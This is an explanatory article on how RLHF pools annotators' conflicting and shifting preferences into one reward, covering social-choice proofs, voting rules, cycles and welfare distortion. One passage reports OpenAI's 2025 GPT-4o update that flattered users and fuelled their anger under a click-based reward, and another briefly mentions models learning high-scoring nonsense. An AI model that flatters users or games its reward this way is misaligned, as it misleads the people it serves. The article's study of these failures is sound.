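# Limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback when human values are assumed to be homogeneous and static

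## How RLHF turns many people's judgements into one score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Companies that build chatbots apply it to a language model that has already learned to predict text. They ask people to compare the model's answers, then fit a scoring function to the comparisons and adjust the model until its answers score highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised the method in 2017, and by 2023 it was the main technique for preparing language models for release. Its practical appeal is that most people find it much easier to recognise a good answer than to write rules for producing one.

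People disagree about what makes an answer good, and the same person may judge differently a month later. A company that fits one fixed scoring function to everyone's judgements treats human values as homogeneous (the same from person to person) and static (the same from one time to another). This does little harm when a user wants a list sorted, but it could do more when the user asks about a family quarrel or an election, because the people judging the answer may take different sides.

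### From comparisons to a trained model

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides RLHF into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the policy. To illustrate, suppose a user writes that her sister refuses to help pay for their father's care, and asks what to do. Answer A advises her to tell her sister plainly that she is behaving badly, while answer B advises her to ask about her sister's circumstances first.

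To collect feedback, the developer shows the prompt and both answers to an annotator, a person whose choice becomes training data. The developer stores the prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y^+$ and the rejected answer $y^-$, but not how strongly the annotator preferred one to the other. Casper and colleagues illustrate this loss of information with an evaluator who values one kind of action at 1 every time, and a riskier kind at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the rest. The evaluator prefers the steady action in 60% of comparisons, although the risky one is worth four times as much on average.

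The developer then fits a reward model, a function $r(x, y)$ that gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single number. The usual link between these numbers and people's choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write as

$$P_x(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

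The left side is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ on prompt $x$. The function $\sigma$ converts the difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the difference.

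To find the scores, the developer minimises the logistic loss over the whole dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in\mathcal{D}} \log\Big(1 + e^{-(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-))}\Big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the reward model, normally a neural network. Each comparison adds a penalty of about 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by 2 points, 0.69 if the two answers tie, and 2.13 if the preferred answer trails by 2. Minimising the total penalty is the same as choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Halpern and colleagues point out that the fitted function must also generalise to new answers, to new prompts, and from the sampled annotators to a wider population of users.

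The last step changes the language model itself. In this setting researchers call it the policy, written $\pi$, because they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each possible answer. The developer looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

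The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, taken over prompts drawn from a distribution $D$ and over the policy's own answers. The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for drifting away from $\pi_{\text{base}}$, the model as it stood before this step. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and it is zero when they match. Without such a penalty, language models in several early experiments learned to produce high-scoring nonsense. The number $\beta$ sets the balance: in Halpern and colleagues' notation a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. (Some other papers use $\beta$ for the weight of the penalty itself, which reverses its meaning.)

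If training reached the exact optimum, the result would have a simple form:

$$\pi^\star(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

Training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators prefer answer B in the case of the two sisters, and that the starting model gave A and B equally often. The fitted scores then differ by $\log(60/40)$, about 0.41. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives B 60% of the time, which matches the split among the annotators. With $\beta = 10$, it gives B about 98% of the time. The developer's choice of $\beta$ can therefore turn a modest majority in the data into near-unanimity in the output, even if the developer has no opinion about the case.

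### Where the two assumptions enter

The function $r(x, y)$ takes a prompt and an answer but has no index for the person judging. Although $r_i(x,y)$ could represent the score that annotator $i$ would give, the standard loss adds up everyone's comparisons as though they came from one source. The homogeneity assumption justifies treating the resulting pooled reward as a measurement. It holds that all annotators share one underlying set of preferences, so their disagreements are noise around it. Casper and colleagues' formal sketch of RLHF reflects this assumption, with one human $\mathcal{H}$, one reward function belonging to that human, and a term for random error.

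Without the index, two very different populations could produce the same 60–40 split, with the same loss and the same scores. In one, everybody wavers and picks B six times in ten. In the other, sixty people in a hundred would always pick B and forty would always pick A. A model that gives B 98% of the time only removes some indecision in the first population, but in the second, forty people in a hundred almost never get the advice they consider right.

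Defenders of RLHF have two partial answers. The first is that the prompt $x$ can include the whole earlier conversation, so a user who has described her own outlook may well get advice that fits it, though one pooled function still determines what counts as fitting. The second is to stop claiming that annotators share their values and to treat the score openly as the result of a vote, as Halpern and colleagues do. Under idealised conditions, that vote is the Borda count, which ranks an option by how often people prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. This answer no longer assumes that people have the same values, but somebody has to defend the voting rule.

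The score $r(x,y)$ also has no variable for time. A comparison made in January has the same weight in the sum as one made in June, and developers usually freeze the reward model while they train the policy against it. This treats values as static, assuming that a person has settled preferences before anyone asks and keeps them afterwards. Developers often collect new comparisons after some rounds of training, but Casper and colleagues describe this as a way to address a different problem, which is that the policy shifts towards kinds of answers on which the reward model is inaccurate. The new labels also bring in newer opinions, but if the developer simply adds them to the old pool, the new score averages old and new opinions together.

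*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) observes that annotators label many examples in a row and that their preferences may shift even in that time, while the training procedure treats each label as independent of the one before.

### Why two labels conflict

Casper and colleagues collected agreement rates of 63% to 77% from three influential RLHF studies published between 2020 and 2022. Some of the rates compare annotators with one another, and some compare annotators with researchers. The remaining 23% to 37% could reflect mistakes as well as differences in values, so the rates cannot show how far people's values differ. For example, two annotators would agree about 63% of the time if everyone held the same values but accidentally picked the wrong answer about one time in four, or if nobody made mistakes but the population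 split three to one on every question.

At least four things can produce a pair of conflicting labels.

Annotators can make careless mistakes because platforms often pay them by the example, which rewards haste, and because judging model output is tiring. More labels per question, better pay and attention checks all help, since mistakes tend to cancel out unless annotators share them. For example, Casper and colleagues mention that annotators who must check text against a list of constraints may come to favour evasive answers as a group.

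Annotators sometimes disagree because they hold different values. One thinks a grown woman owes her father money and her sister the truth, while another thinks peace between siblings comes first. Collecting more labels measures this disagreement more precisely but doesn't resolve it. The developer has to decide whose view prevails in which situation, or keep more than one score.

*Different readings of the question.* Annotators who agree about the sisters may still disagree about what "helpful" means on the form. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) note in *Helpful, harmless, honest?* that, for an influential 2022 paper, researchers at the AI company Anthropic mostly let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Clearer instructions would remove some of this conflict, but they would also decide for the annotators a question on which people's values may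 differ.

Some annotators have no settled preference about the question they are asked. Someone who has never thought about duties between siblings must still choose an answer to complete the task. That choice may be a non-attitude, given without any real opinion, or a constructed preference, formed on the spot from what the wording brings to mind. Researchers can address this by letting people abstain, asking them again later, or giving such labels less weight, but annotation forms usually leave little room for this. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) found that most studies did not let annotators reject both answers.

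The standard loss treats all four the same way, and a remedy for one can make another worse. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers take a majority vote on each comparison before fitting the reward model. This is sensible if the minority made a mistake, but if they meant their answer, the vote removes their view before training begins.

### How the critique developed

The mathematics of reinforcement learning comes largely from control theory, where success is clearly defined, for example as using the least energy over the course of a task. Lambert and colleagues trace the difficulty to the move from control to language. Engineers kept the optimisation methods but replaced the definite target with a model of human preferences, which has no comparable standard of success. Rewards in control are stable by design, so the same action in the same state returns the same value, but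 preferences, they write, "constantly drift". They list unstated assumptions of RLHF, including that this drift does not make the reward a worse target and that a single model can represent many users by aggregating their judgements.

Jan Leike and colleagues, early proponents of this approach, argued in 2018 that learning a reward from feedback was "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", provided that people supplied enough feedback. The loss does accept comparisons from any moral outlook, but that does not mean it can combine two opposed outlooks without favouring one of them. Lambert and colleagues respond that the organisation building the application has to state whose preferences it included and how it weighed them.

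Researchers seldom discussed this at first. Kirk and colleagues reviewed 95 papers on steering language models with human feedback, most of them found in a search that ended in February 2023. They concluded that the methods often rested on "unsatisfactory simplifying assumptions" about the stability, universality and objectivity of preferences. In many of the papers, researchers aimed for "high-quality" output without asking whether people agree on what that is.

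In 2023, Casper and colleagues divided the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better practice could solve, and fundamental ones, which would require a method other than RLHF. They classed careless labelling as tractable, but not the problem that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society, which they classed as fundamental. They also classed as fundamental the difficulty of capturing even one person's values, which depend on context and change over time. They argued that current techniques model differences between evaluators as noise, so "the majority wins" and under-represented groups may lose.

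Casper and colleagues say the distinction between fundamental problems with RLHF and other problems is soft, and it depends on what one counts as RLHF. A developer who fits a separate reward model for each of five groups still collects feedback, fits rewards and optimises a policy. Whether this repairs RLHF or replaces it is partly a matter of naming, but the objection to a single reward function holds either way.

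By 2024 some critics were asking what to build instead. In "Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment", Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argued that RLHF fits a model to the "average" preference and discards variation that should count as information. They defined three targets for a model that serves people with different values. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers, so the woman in the example would read the case for both frankness and patience. A steerable model adopts a particular outlook on request. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. The targets conflict, because a model that matched the 60–40 split exactly would give 40 users in a hundred only the blunt advice. Sorensen and colleagues also concede that RLHF may already push models towards the Overton kind, to the extent that annotators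 like balanced answers.

### What laboratories use now

The critique still matters because at least two leading companies continue to train on human comparisons, according to their own documents. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data, instruction-tuning data and reinforcement-learning data among the material for the later training of its Gemini 3 Pro family. Neither company discloses how much preference data it uses, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a model's behaviour comes from a pooled reward.

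OpenAI's position is less clear. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists data from vendors and experienced professionals, user interactions and synthetic data. It doesn't mention preference comparisons, but this proves little because the form has no question about them. In 2025 the company was certainly training on users' reactions. That April it released an update to its GPT‑4o model, which it began to withdraw three days later. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model had flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Part of the cause, according to an OpenAI passage quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, was a new reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which had weakened the main signal that had been keeping flattery in check. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI added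 that it had concentrated on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with the product change over time. The static-values assumption failed in this commercial product because the company had treated a click, which records approval at one moment, as a guide to what users would want later.

Developers now train models with other signals as well as human comparisons. For mathematics and programming, they can use rewards that a program checks automatically, by testing whether the proof is valid or the code runs, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, for example, mentions reinforcement learning on theorem-proving data as well as human-preference data. The critique barely applies to training on these checkable rewards. However, no program can check whether a woman should confront her sister, and annotators'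 values diverge on questions of that sort.

In AI feedback, a developer gives a language model a written principle and two answers, asks which answer fits the principle better, and uses the reply in place of an annotator's label. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are long documents of such principles, and both companies use them to guide training. Under one early Anthropic instruction, which Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues criticise, the model chose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would more likely give. Wise people can disagree about the case of the sisters, where honesty and politeness favour different answers. The labelling model has to pick one answer, and it will tend to pick the same one each time. If it does, the data will contain no trace of the disagreement that forty dissenting annotators would have recorded.

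Halpern and colleagues say that written principles move the aggregation problem "one level up". People with different values must first agree on the text, and someone must then use discretion when two principles conflict. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), for example, surveyed over 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with the Model Spec. The respondents largely agreed with it, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they did not. Anyone can read and object to the principles, an advantage over a reward model with millions of fitted parameters. But the procedure still turns a thousand people's judgements into one standard, and the company chooses which disagreements lead to a change.

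Written principles can also keep up with changing public opinion, but only as often as they are revised. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as an evolving document that OpenAI has changed substantially since 2024, partly in response to public feedback. Such revisions can reflect shifts in what the public says it wants, but not changes in one person's views, such as when a user changes her mind about her sister a week after a quarrel.

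## Proofs about pooling conflicting preferences

A developer who fits one score to everyone's comparisons is in effect counting votes. Scholars of social choice theory, the mathematical study of combining many people's preferences into one decision, have compared ways of counting votes since the eighteenth century. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have used their methods to prove what RLHF does when annotators disagree. The proofs rely on assumptions about how people choose and how the developer fits the scores, not on data about real people. Some of these assumptions are much more realistic than others.

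### One score per answer produces a Borda count

In the case of the two sisters, answer A advised speaking plainly and answer B advised asking questions first. Suppose a third answer, C, advises the woman to ask first and then say plainly what she expects. Suppose also that 55% of annotators rank A over C over B, and the other 45% rank C over B over A.

A wins 55% of its comparisons with each of B and C, so its Borda score, or average win rate, is 0.55. C wins 45% of the time against A and 100% against B, so its score is 0.725. B wins 45% of the time against A and never against C, so its score is 0.225. C has the highest score, although a majority prefers A to C.

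Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that the standard loss always ranks answers this way in the idealised case where the developer has unlimited comparisons, draws the pairs at random and lets each answer's score vary freely. Halpern and colleagues trace the key mathematical identity to a 1929 paper on tournaments by Ernst Zermelo.

The proof is short. Suppose that there are $n$ answers and that annotators see every pair equally often. Up to a constant factor, the loss is

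$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{y\neq z} P(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big),$$

where $P(y\succ z)$ is the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which gives

$$\sum_{z\neq y}\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)=\sum_{z\neq y}P(y\succ z).$$

The right side is $n-1$ times the Borda score of $y$, and the left side is the fitted scores' prediction of that total. Adding ½ to both sides, which counts $y$ as tied with itself, turns the left side into $f(r(y))$, where $f(t)=\sum_z \sigma(t-r(z))$ sums over all $n$ answers and does not depend on $y$. Since $f$ increases with $t$, an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted score.

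So the fit reproduces each answer's overall win rate, but it may get individual pairs wrong. In the example, if A scores 0, C scores about 0.53 and B about −0.99. These scores imply that 63% of annotators prefer C to A, when only 45% do. C scores higher than A because all annotators prefer C to B, while only 55% prefer A to B. If the starting model gave the three answers equally often, training with $\beta = 10$ would make it give C more than 99% of the time.

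The result changes if the developer first takes a majority vote on each pair, as many do. A then beats both B and C, C beats B, and a model fitted to these labels ranks A first. Halpern and colleagues identify this procedure as the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. The same people's opinions thus produce two different models, depending on a step that looks like a detail of data cleaning.

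Collecting only one label per pair has a similar effect. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. But the recorded majority for a pair is then one person's opinion, which may differ from the majority opinion in the population.

A defender of Borda's choice of C can point out that C is everybody's first or second choice, whereas 45% of annotators put A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over the support of a narrow majority, and many people would want that in advice on a family quarrel. Critics reply that the rule favours bland answers. The data cannot settle this, because the two sides disagree about what a fair compromise is. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, observe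 that preference learning applies a rule of this kind even when its designers mean to stay neutral.

The rule's sensitivity to answers that nobody puts first is harder to defend. With B in the pool, C wins because it beats B easily. If the developer never shows annotators B, A beats C by 55 to 45. A also overtakes C, by 0.51 to 0.505, if the pool contains nine near-identical versions of A that tie with one another, because C then meets B in only one comparison out of ten. Language models produce paraphrases easily, so the mix of answers in the pool may reflect what the model tends to generate as much as what anyone prefers. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Procaccia and colleagues, who give less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but the developer must then decide which answers count as close.

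Voters can also gain under Borda by misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 55% falsely rank B above C, C's score falls to 0.45, B's rises to 0.5 and A wins with 0.55. A crowd worker paid per example has little reason to try this, but an organised group of users might.

### A unanimous preference can come out reversed

The Borda theorem assumes that each answer's score can be set independently. A real reward model must compute scores from features of the text, since otherwise it could not score an answer that nobody has rated. Borda guarantees that if every annotator prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer scores higher. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this guarantee can fail when scores must be computed from features.

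One theorem concerns linear reward models, which multiply each feature of an answer by a fitted weight and add up the results. It covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad class of similar losses. For each of these losses, there is some set of answers and some population for which every annotator prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$, yet the fitted model scores $y^-$ higher. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the construction uses two answers that differ by a vanishingly small amount.

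A small example works the same way. Suppose a reward model's only inputs are how frank an answer is and how much practical detail it contains. For 60% of annotators, an answer is worth its frankness plus five times its detail. The other 40% dislike frankness (weight −1) and slightly dislike detail (weight −0.1). All annotators compare every pair of the four answers below and always choose the one worth more to them.

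| Answer | Frankness | Detail | Worth to the 60% | Worth to the 40% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 1 | 6 | −1.1 | 0.50 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 5 | −0.1 | 0.31 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F′ | −0.01 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.0097 | −0.001 |

Everyone prefers F′ to F, the majority for its extra detail and the minority for its slightly softer tone. But the Bradley–Terry loss is smallest when frankness has a weight of about 0.19 and detail a weight of about 0.31, and with these weights F scores higher than F′. The labels record only which answer won each comparison, so they don't show that the majority cares five times as much about detail as about frankness. A linear model could have ranked the answers correctly. The majority's own weights, 1 for frankness and 5 for detail, rank them D, E, F′, F, which agrees with the majority on every pair. The fitting procedure doesn't produce this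 ranking because it minimises the total loss across all the comparisons, and the pair F and F′ hardly affects that total.

The theorem may matter little in practice. In the example, F and F′ are almost the same answer, so nobody suffers much from the mistake. Developers also usually train the features along with the weights, which gives the model more freedom than the theorem allows. Halpern and colleagues treat the linear case as a convenient simplification, but they report that *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extended the failure to richer kinds of reward model. They value the result mainly because it concerns a minimum requirement, which every standard voting rule meets when it can rank the options freely.

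Other ways of fitting a linear reward do better. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Micha, 2025), a short summary of the joint work, describes a modified Copeland rule that always respects unanimity and matches the majority on every pair whenever some linear reward can. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates the two requirements less often than Bradley–Terry fitting does. At least for linear models, a developer can therefore have these properties while keeping a single score.

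### Majority cycles

When annotators disagree, sometimes no single score can match the majority preference on every pair of answers. Suppose a third of annotators rank answer A over B over C, a third rank B over C over A, and a third rank C over A over B. Each annotator is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, a pattern called a Condorcet cycle. To match all three majorities, A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which is impossible. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these preferences gives the three answers equal scores, so the model predicts an even split on every pair.

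*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if no pair is tied, some score agrees with the majority on every pair exactly when there is no cycle. The argument just given shows that a cycle rules out such a score. Conversely, majorities without ties or cycles put the answers in a single order, and the developer can score the answers by numbering them from bottom to top. The first example about the two sisters contains no cycle, so a score that ranks A above C above B agrees with all its majorities. The usual loss fails to find that score, but this is a fault of the fitting rule and would not justify abandoning scores altogether.

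Liu and colleagues simulated random divisions of a population among the six possible rankings of three answers and found a cycle in about 6% of them. They also proved that, with at least three annotators and $n$ answers, the probability of a cycle is at least $1-c_1e^{-c_2n}$ for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, so a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. They conclude that, "with high probability", a reward model cannot accurately capture human preferences.

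This conclusion depends heavily on how the annotators' rankings arise. In one version of the theorem, each annotator picks a ranking completely at random. Any two answers then have equal support in the wider population, so there is no majority preference for a score to capture. Any cycle comes from which annotators happen to be on the panel.

The other version uses the Luce model, which gives each answer $y_i$ a positive weight $\lambda_i$, so some answers can be more popular than others. An annotator builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing one of the remaining answers, with probability proportional to its weight. All annotators draw from the same distribution, so their rankings differ by chance and not because of lasting differences in values. The probability that an annotator ranks $y_i$ above $y_j$ is $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with $\log\lambda_i$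 as the score. A single set of scores therefore describes the whole population exactly, even though small panels drawn from it can produce cycles.

The constants in this version depend on the number of annotators, so the theorem does not show that cycles would persist in a very large panel. The number of answers grows in the theorem, although *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* describes the result as one about a growing pool of annotators. Real opinions also have more structure than random rankings. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that cycles cannot arise if the options lie along a line and each person prefers options closer to a favourite point. Advice that runs from blunt to gentle may roughly fit this pattern. Questions that involve several independent considerations are more likely to produce cycles.

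Moreover, a cycle somewhere among thousands of possible answers need not affect which one is best. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats them all. They prove that Condorcet winners, answers that beat every other by majority, also become rare as the number of answers grows. With three annotators, the probability of a winner falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of answers. This proof, however, uses the same assumptions about random rankings.

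### Choosing between policies without a score

A developer can avoid cycles among answers by comparing whole policies. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to predict which of two answers people would prefer and then makes two policies compete. The aim is to find

$$\pi^\star\in\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi'),$$

where $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that people prefer an answer from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. The result is the policy that does best against its toughest opponent. For a single prompt, and without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, this policy is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, make the case for this rule as a goal for alignment.

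In the cycle above, the maximal lottery gives each answer a third of the time, so the output preserves the disagreement. Liu and colleagues proved that, when no pair is tied, Nash learning mixes answers exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. If there is one, the policy always gives that answer. They present the mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences.

However, it preserves them only when majorities conflict. In the first example, A beats both other answers, so an unpenalised Nash policy always gives A, which 45% of the annotators rank last. The Borda count gives C, which nobody ranks last. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* illustrates the opposite intuition with five people ranking three colours. Three rank blue first, red second and green last, while the other two rank red first and blue last. Borda selects red, which the paper presents as counterintuitive. Choosing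 between the majority's favourite and the broadly acceptable option requires a judgement about fairness that neither method provides.

### What a comparison hides about welfare

Both methods count how many people prefer an answer, but one might care instead about how much it benefits them. Suppose 60% of annotators value A at 0.6 and C at 0.5, while the other 40% value A at 0 and C at 0.9. If everyone chooses the answer they value more, 60% of the labels favour A. But average welfare is $0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0=0.36$ for A and $0.6\times0.5+0.4\times0.9=0.66$ for C. C's average is higher because the majority values it only 0.1 less than A, while the minority values it 0.9 more.

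No amount of such data would reveal this. If the 60% instead valued A at 0.9 and C at 0.1, and the 40% valued A at 0.5 and C at 0.6, the labels would be the same, but A would now have the higher average welfare, at 0.74 against 0.30. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that for any fixed procedure that learns from unlimited comparisons, there is some population for which it ranks the answers differently than average utility would.

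Their example is a chatbot for American students applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for students from poor families. Training therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This slightly improves the service for most students but seriously harms the few who need the money.

They also found that the problem disappears when people's departures from the average utility are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, without unusual gaps. The Borda ranking then matches the ranking by average utility. This assumption may be reasonable for answers that differ in clarity or style. It fails when one answer divides people sharply and another leaves them all mildly content, which is typical of advice about a conflict.

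Average welfare also has problems. Calculating it requires putting different people's gains on a common scale, but a 0.9 from one annotator may not mean the same as a 0.9 from another. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A rule that ignores the intensity of preferences avoids giving those people extra weight.

Inconsistent choices can help by making the labels reflect how strong people's preferences are. Suppose people with a slight preference choose almost at random between two answers, while people with a strong preference nearly always choose the one they prefer. The 60% in the first population would then pick A only slightly more often than C, whereas the 40% would almost always pick C. If people chose the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1% of the time, only about 37% of the labels would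 favour A, and the majority would favour C, which has the higher average welfare.

### How much welfare RLHF can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) used this kind of random choice to measure how large the loss can get. In their model, person $i$ has a utility $u_i(y)$ between 0 and 1 for each answer $y$ and prefers $y$ to $z$ with probability $\sigma\big(\kappa(u_i(y)-u_i(z))\big)$. The number $\kappa$ measures how reliably people choose what they value more. At $\kappa\approx4.6$, a person chooses an answer of utility 0 over one of utility 1 about 1% of the time. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any permitted policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means the method may achieve only half the average utility that was possible.

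Some loss is unavoidable. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}},$$

which is about 2.34 when $\kappa\approx4.6$. To see why, suppose that about 2.3% of people value one answer at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values that answer at 0 and all the others at 0.01. The few strong preferences and the many faint ones balance, so every comparison comes out even. The minority's answer is worth 2.34 times as much on average as any other, but nothing in the labels distinguishes it, and with many answers to choose from the developer can only guess.

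Nash learning achieves this best possible guarantee, but RLHF does worse. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, RLHF's distortion grows at least in proportion to $\kappa$ when $\kappa$ is large, and never exceeds the square of the best guarantee, or about 5.5 in this case. With a limit on drift, the distortion can grow exponentially with $\kappa$, and it has no upper bound if the developer chooses the two answers in each pair in a correlated way.

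The exponential case relies on comparisons with an answer that the trained model can almost never give. Suppose that 95% of people value answer K at 1, G at 0.22 and H at 0, while 5% value H at 1 and the other two at 0. The developer almost always asks annotators to compare G or H with K. With $\kappa\approx4.6$, H beats K in 5.9% of comparisons and G beats K in 5.1%, so H receives a higher score than G. This does no harm if the model can give K, but if the starting model almost never gives K and the limit on drift keeps it that way, training will favour H over G, even though 70% of people would choose G in a direct comparison and its average utility is 0.21 against 0.05 for H.

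This result suggested that RLHF could serve a diverse population very poorly. The following year, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, showed that the result depends on a mismatch between the answers annotators compare and the starting model's output. Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both papers. The later one analysed a version of RLHF that cuts off extreme scores. If the compared answers come from the same distribution as the starting model's output, this version's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. If the distributions differ, the loss grows with the size of the mismatch. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) had anticipated that Borda would probably do better without a strong mismatch.

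A developer can get close to this condition by asking annotators to compare fresh answers from the model it is about to train. Reusing comparisons of another model's answers, or of answers from much earlier in training, creates the mismatch. The summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF does not usually break down just because users have diverse preferences. This is a strong reply to the critics about average welfare, but it leaves open how that welfare is distributed.

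### What a second comparison adds

The limit on what labels can reveal assumes that each person makes one comparison. A 60–40 split in the labels, for example, could come from a population that wavers or from one that is firmly divided. If the developer asks each person the same question twice and the wavering is independent, 48% of the wavering population will give two different answers, but nobody in the divided population will. Two labels per person can therefore distinguish indecision from division, which one label per person cannot do, however many people are asked.

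Halpern and colleagues report more general versions of this result, in which people's rewards are linear in known features. Under further mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how many people of each type the population contains. The developer could then pursue any goal, such as favoring an answer that everyone finds decent over one that half the population loves and half hates. Asking annotators to choose the best of three answers can also help, and so can recording how long they take to decide.

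The standard loss discards this extra information by pooling all labels. Gölz and colleagues found that even with several comparisons per person, the same lower bound on distortion applies to both RLHF and Nash learning. A better method would have to keep each label linked to the person who gave it, so it would need different data as well as a different formula.

### Groups far from the average

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved what they call an impossibility result about groups. They divide the population into groups, where group $u$ has a share $w_u$ of the population and its own reward parameters $\phi_u$. A single reward fitted to everyone has parameters $\phi^*$. They measure the difference between two groups by total variation distance, which is 0 if the groups' preferences match and 1 if they are completely opposed. They then show that

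$$\|\phi^*-\phi_u\|\;\ge\;\frac{\varepsilon\,(1-w_u)}{4D}.$$

Here $D$ is an upper limit on the size of the reward model's features. The number $\varepsilon$ measures how much further group $u$ is from some reference group than any other group is, and the result requires it to be positive. If there are only two groups, $\varepsilon$ is the distance between them. For two completely opposed groups, $\varepsilon(1-w_u)$ is 0.95 for a group that makes up 5% of the population and 0.05 for the other. The smaller and more unusual a group is, the further the pooled reward must be from the group's own reward.

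The main theorem extends this to the trained model. It gives a lower bound on how much worse the policy trained on the pooled reward does than the best policy for group $u$, measured by that group's own reward. This bound also grows with $\varepsilon(1-w_u)$.

The result is narrower than the word "impossibility" suggests. The pooled reward may perfectly suit a group whose views lie between those of two opposed groups, and the condition on $\varepsilon$ excludes such a group. The proof also assumes that one reward reproduces the population's averaged preferences exactly. This is false in the first example about the sisters, where the best single reward implied that 63% prefer C to A when only 45% do. The guaranteed gap depends on constants describing the features and the policy, so it could be tiny in a real system.

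Whether or not it was trained with RLHF, any policy that gives everyone the same answers without knowing who is asking must disappoint at least one of two groups that want opposite things. Chakraborty and colleagues propose instead fitting several rewards and training the policy to do as well as possible for the worst-off group, and they test this on language models. Their method distributes the disappointment differently, but a developer could remove it only by giving different groups different answers.

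### How often the bad cases occur

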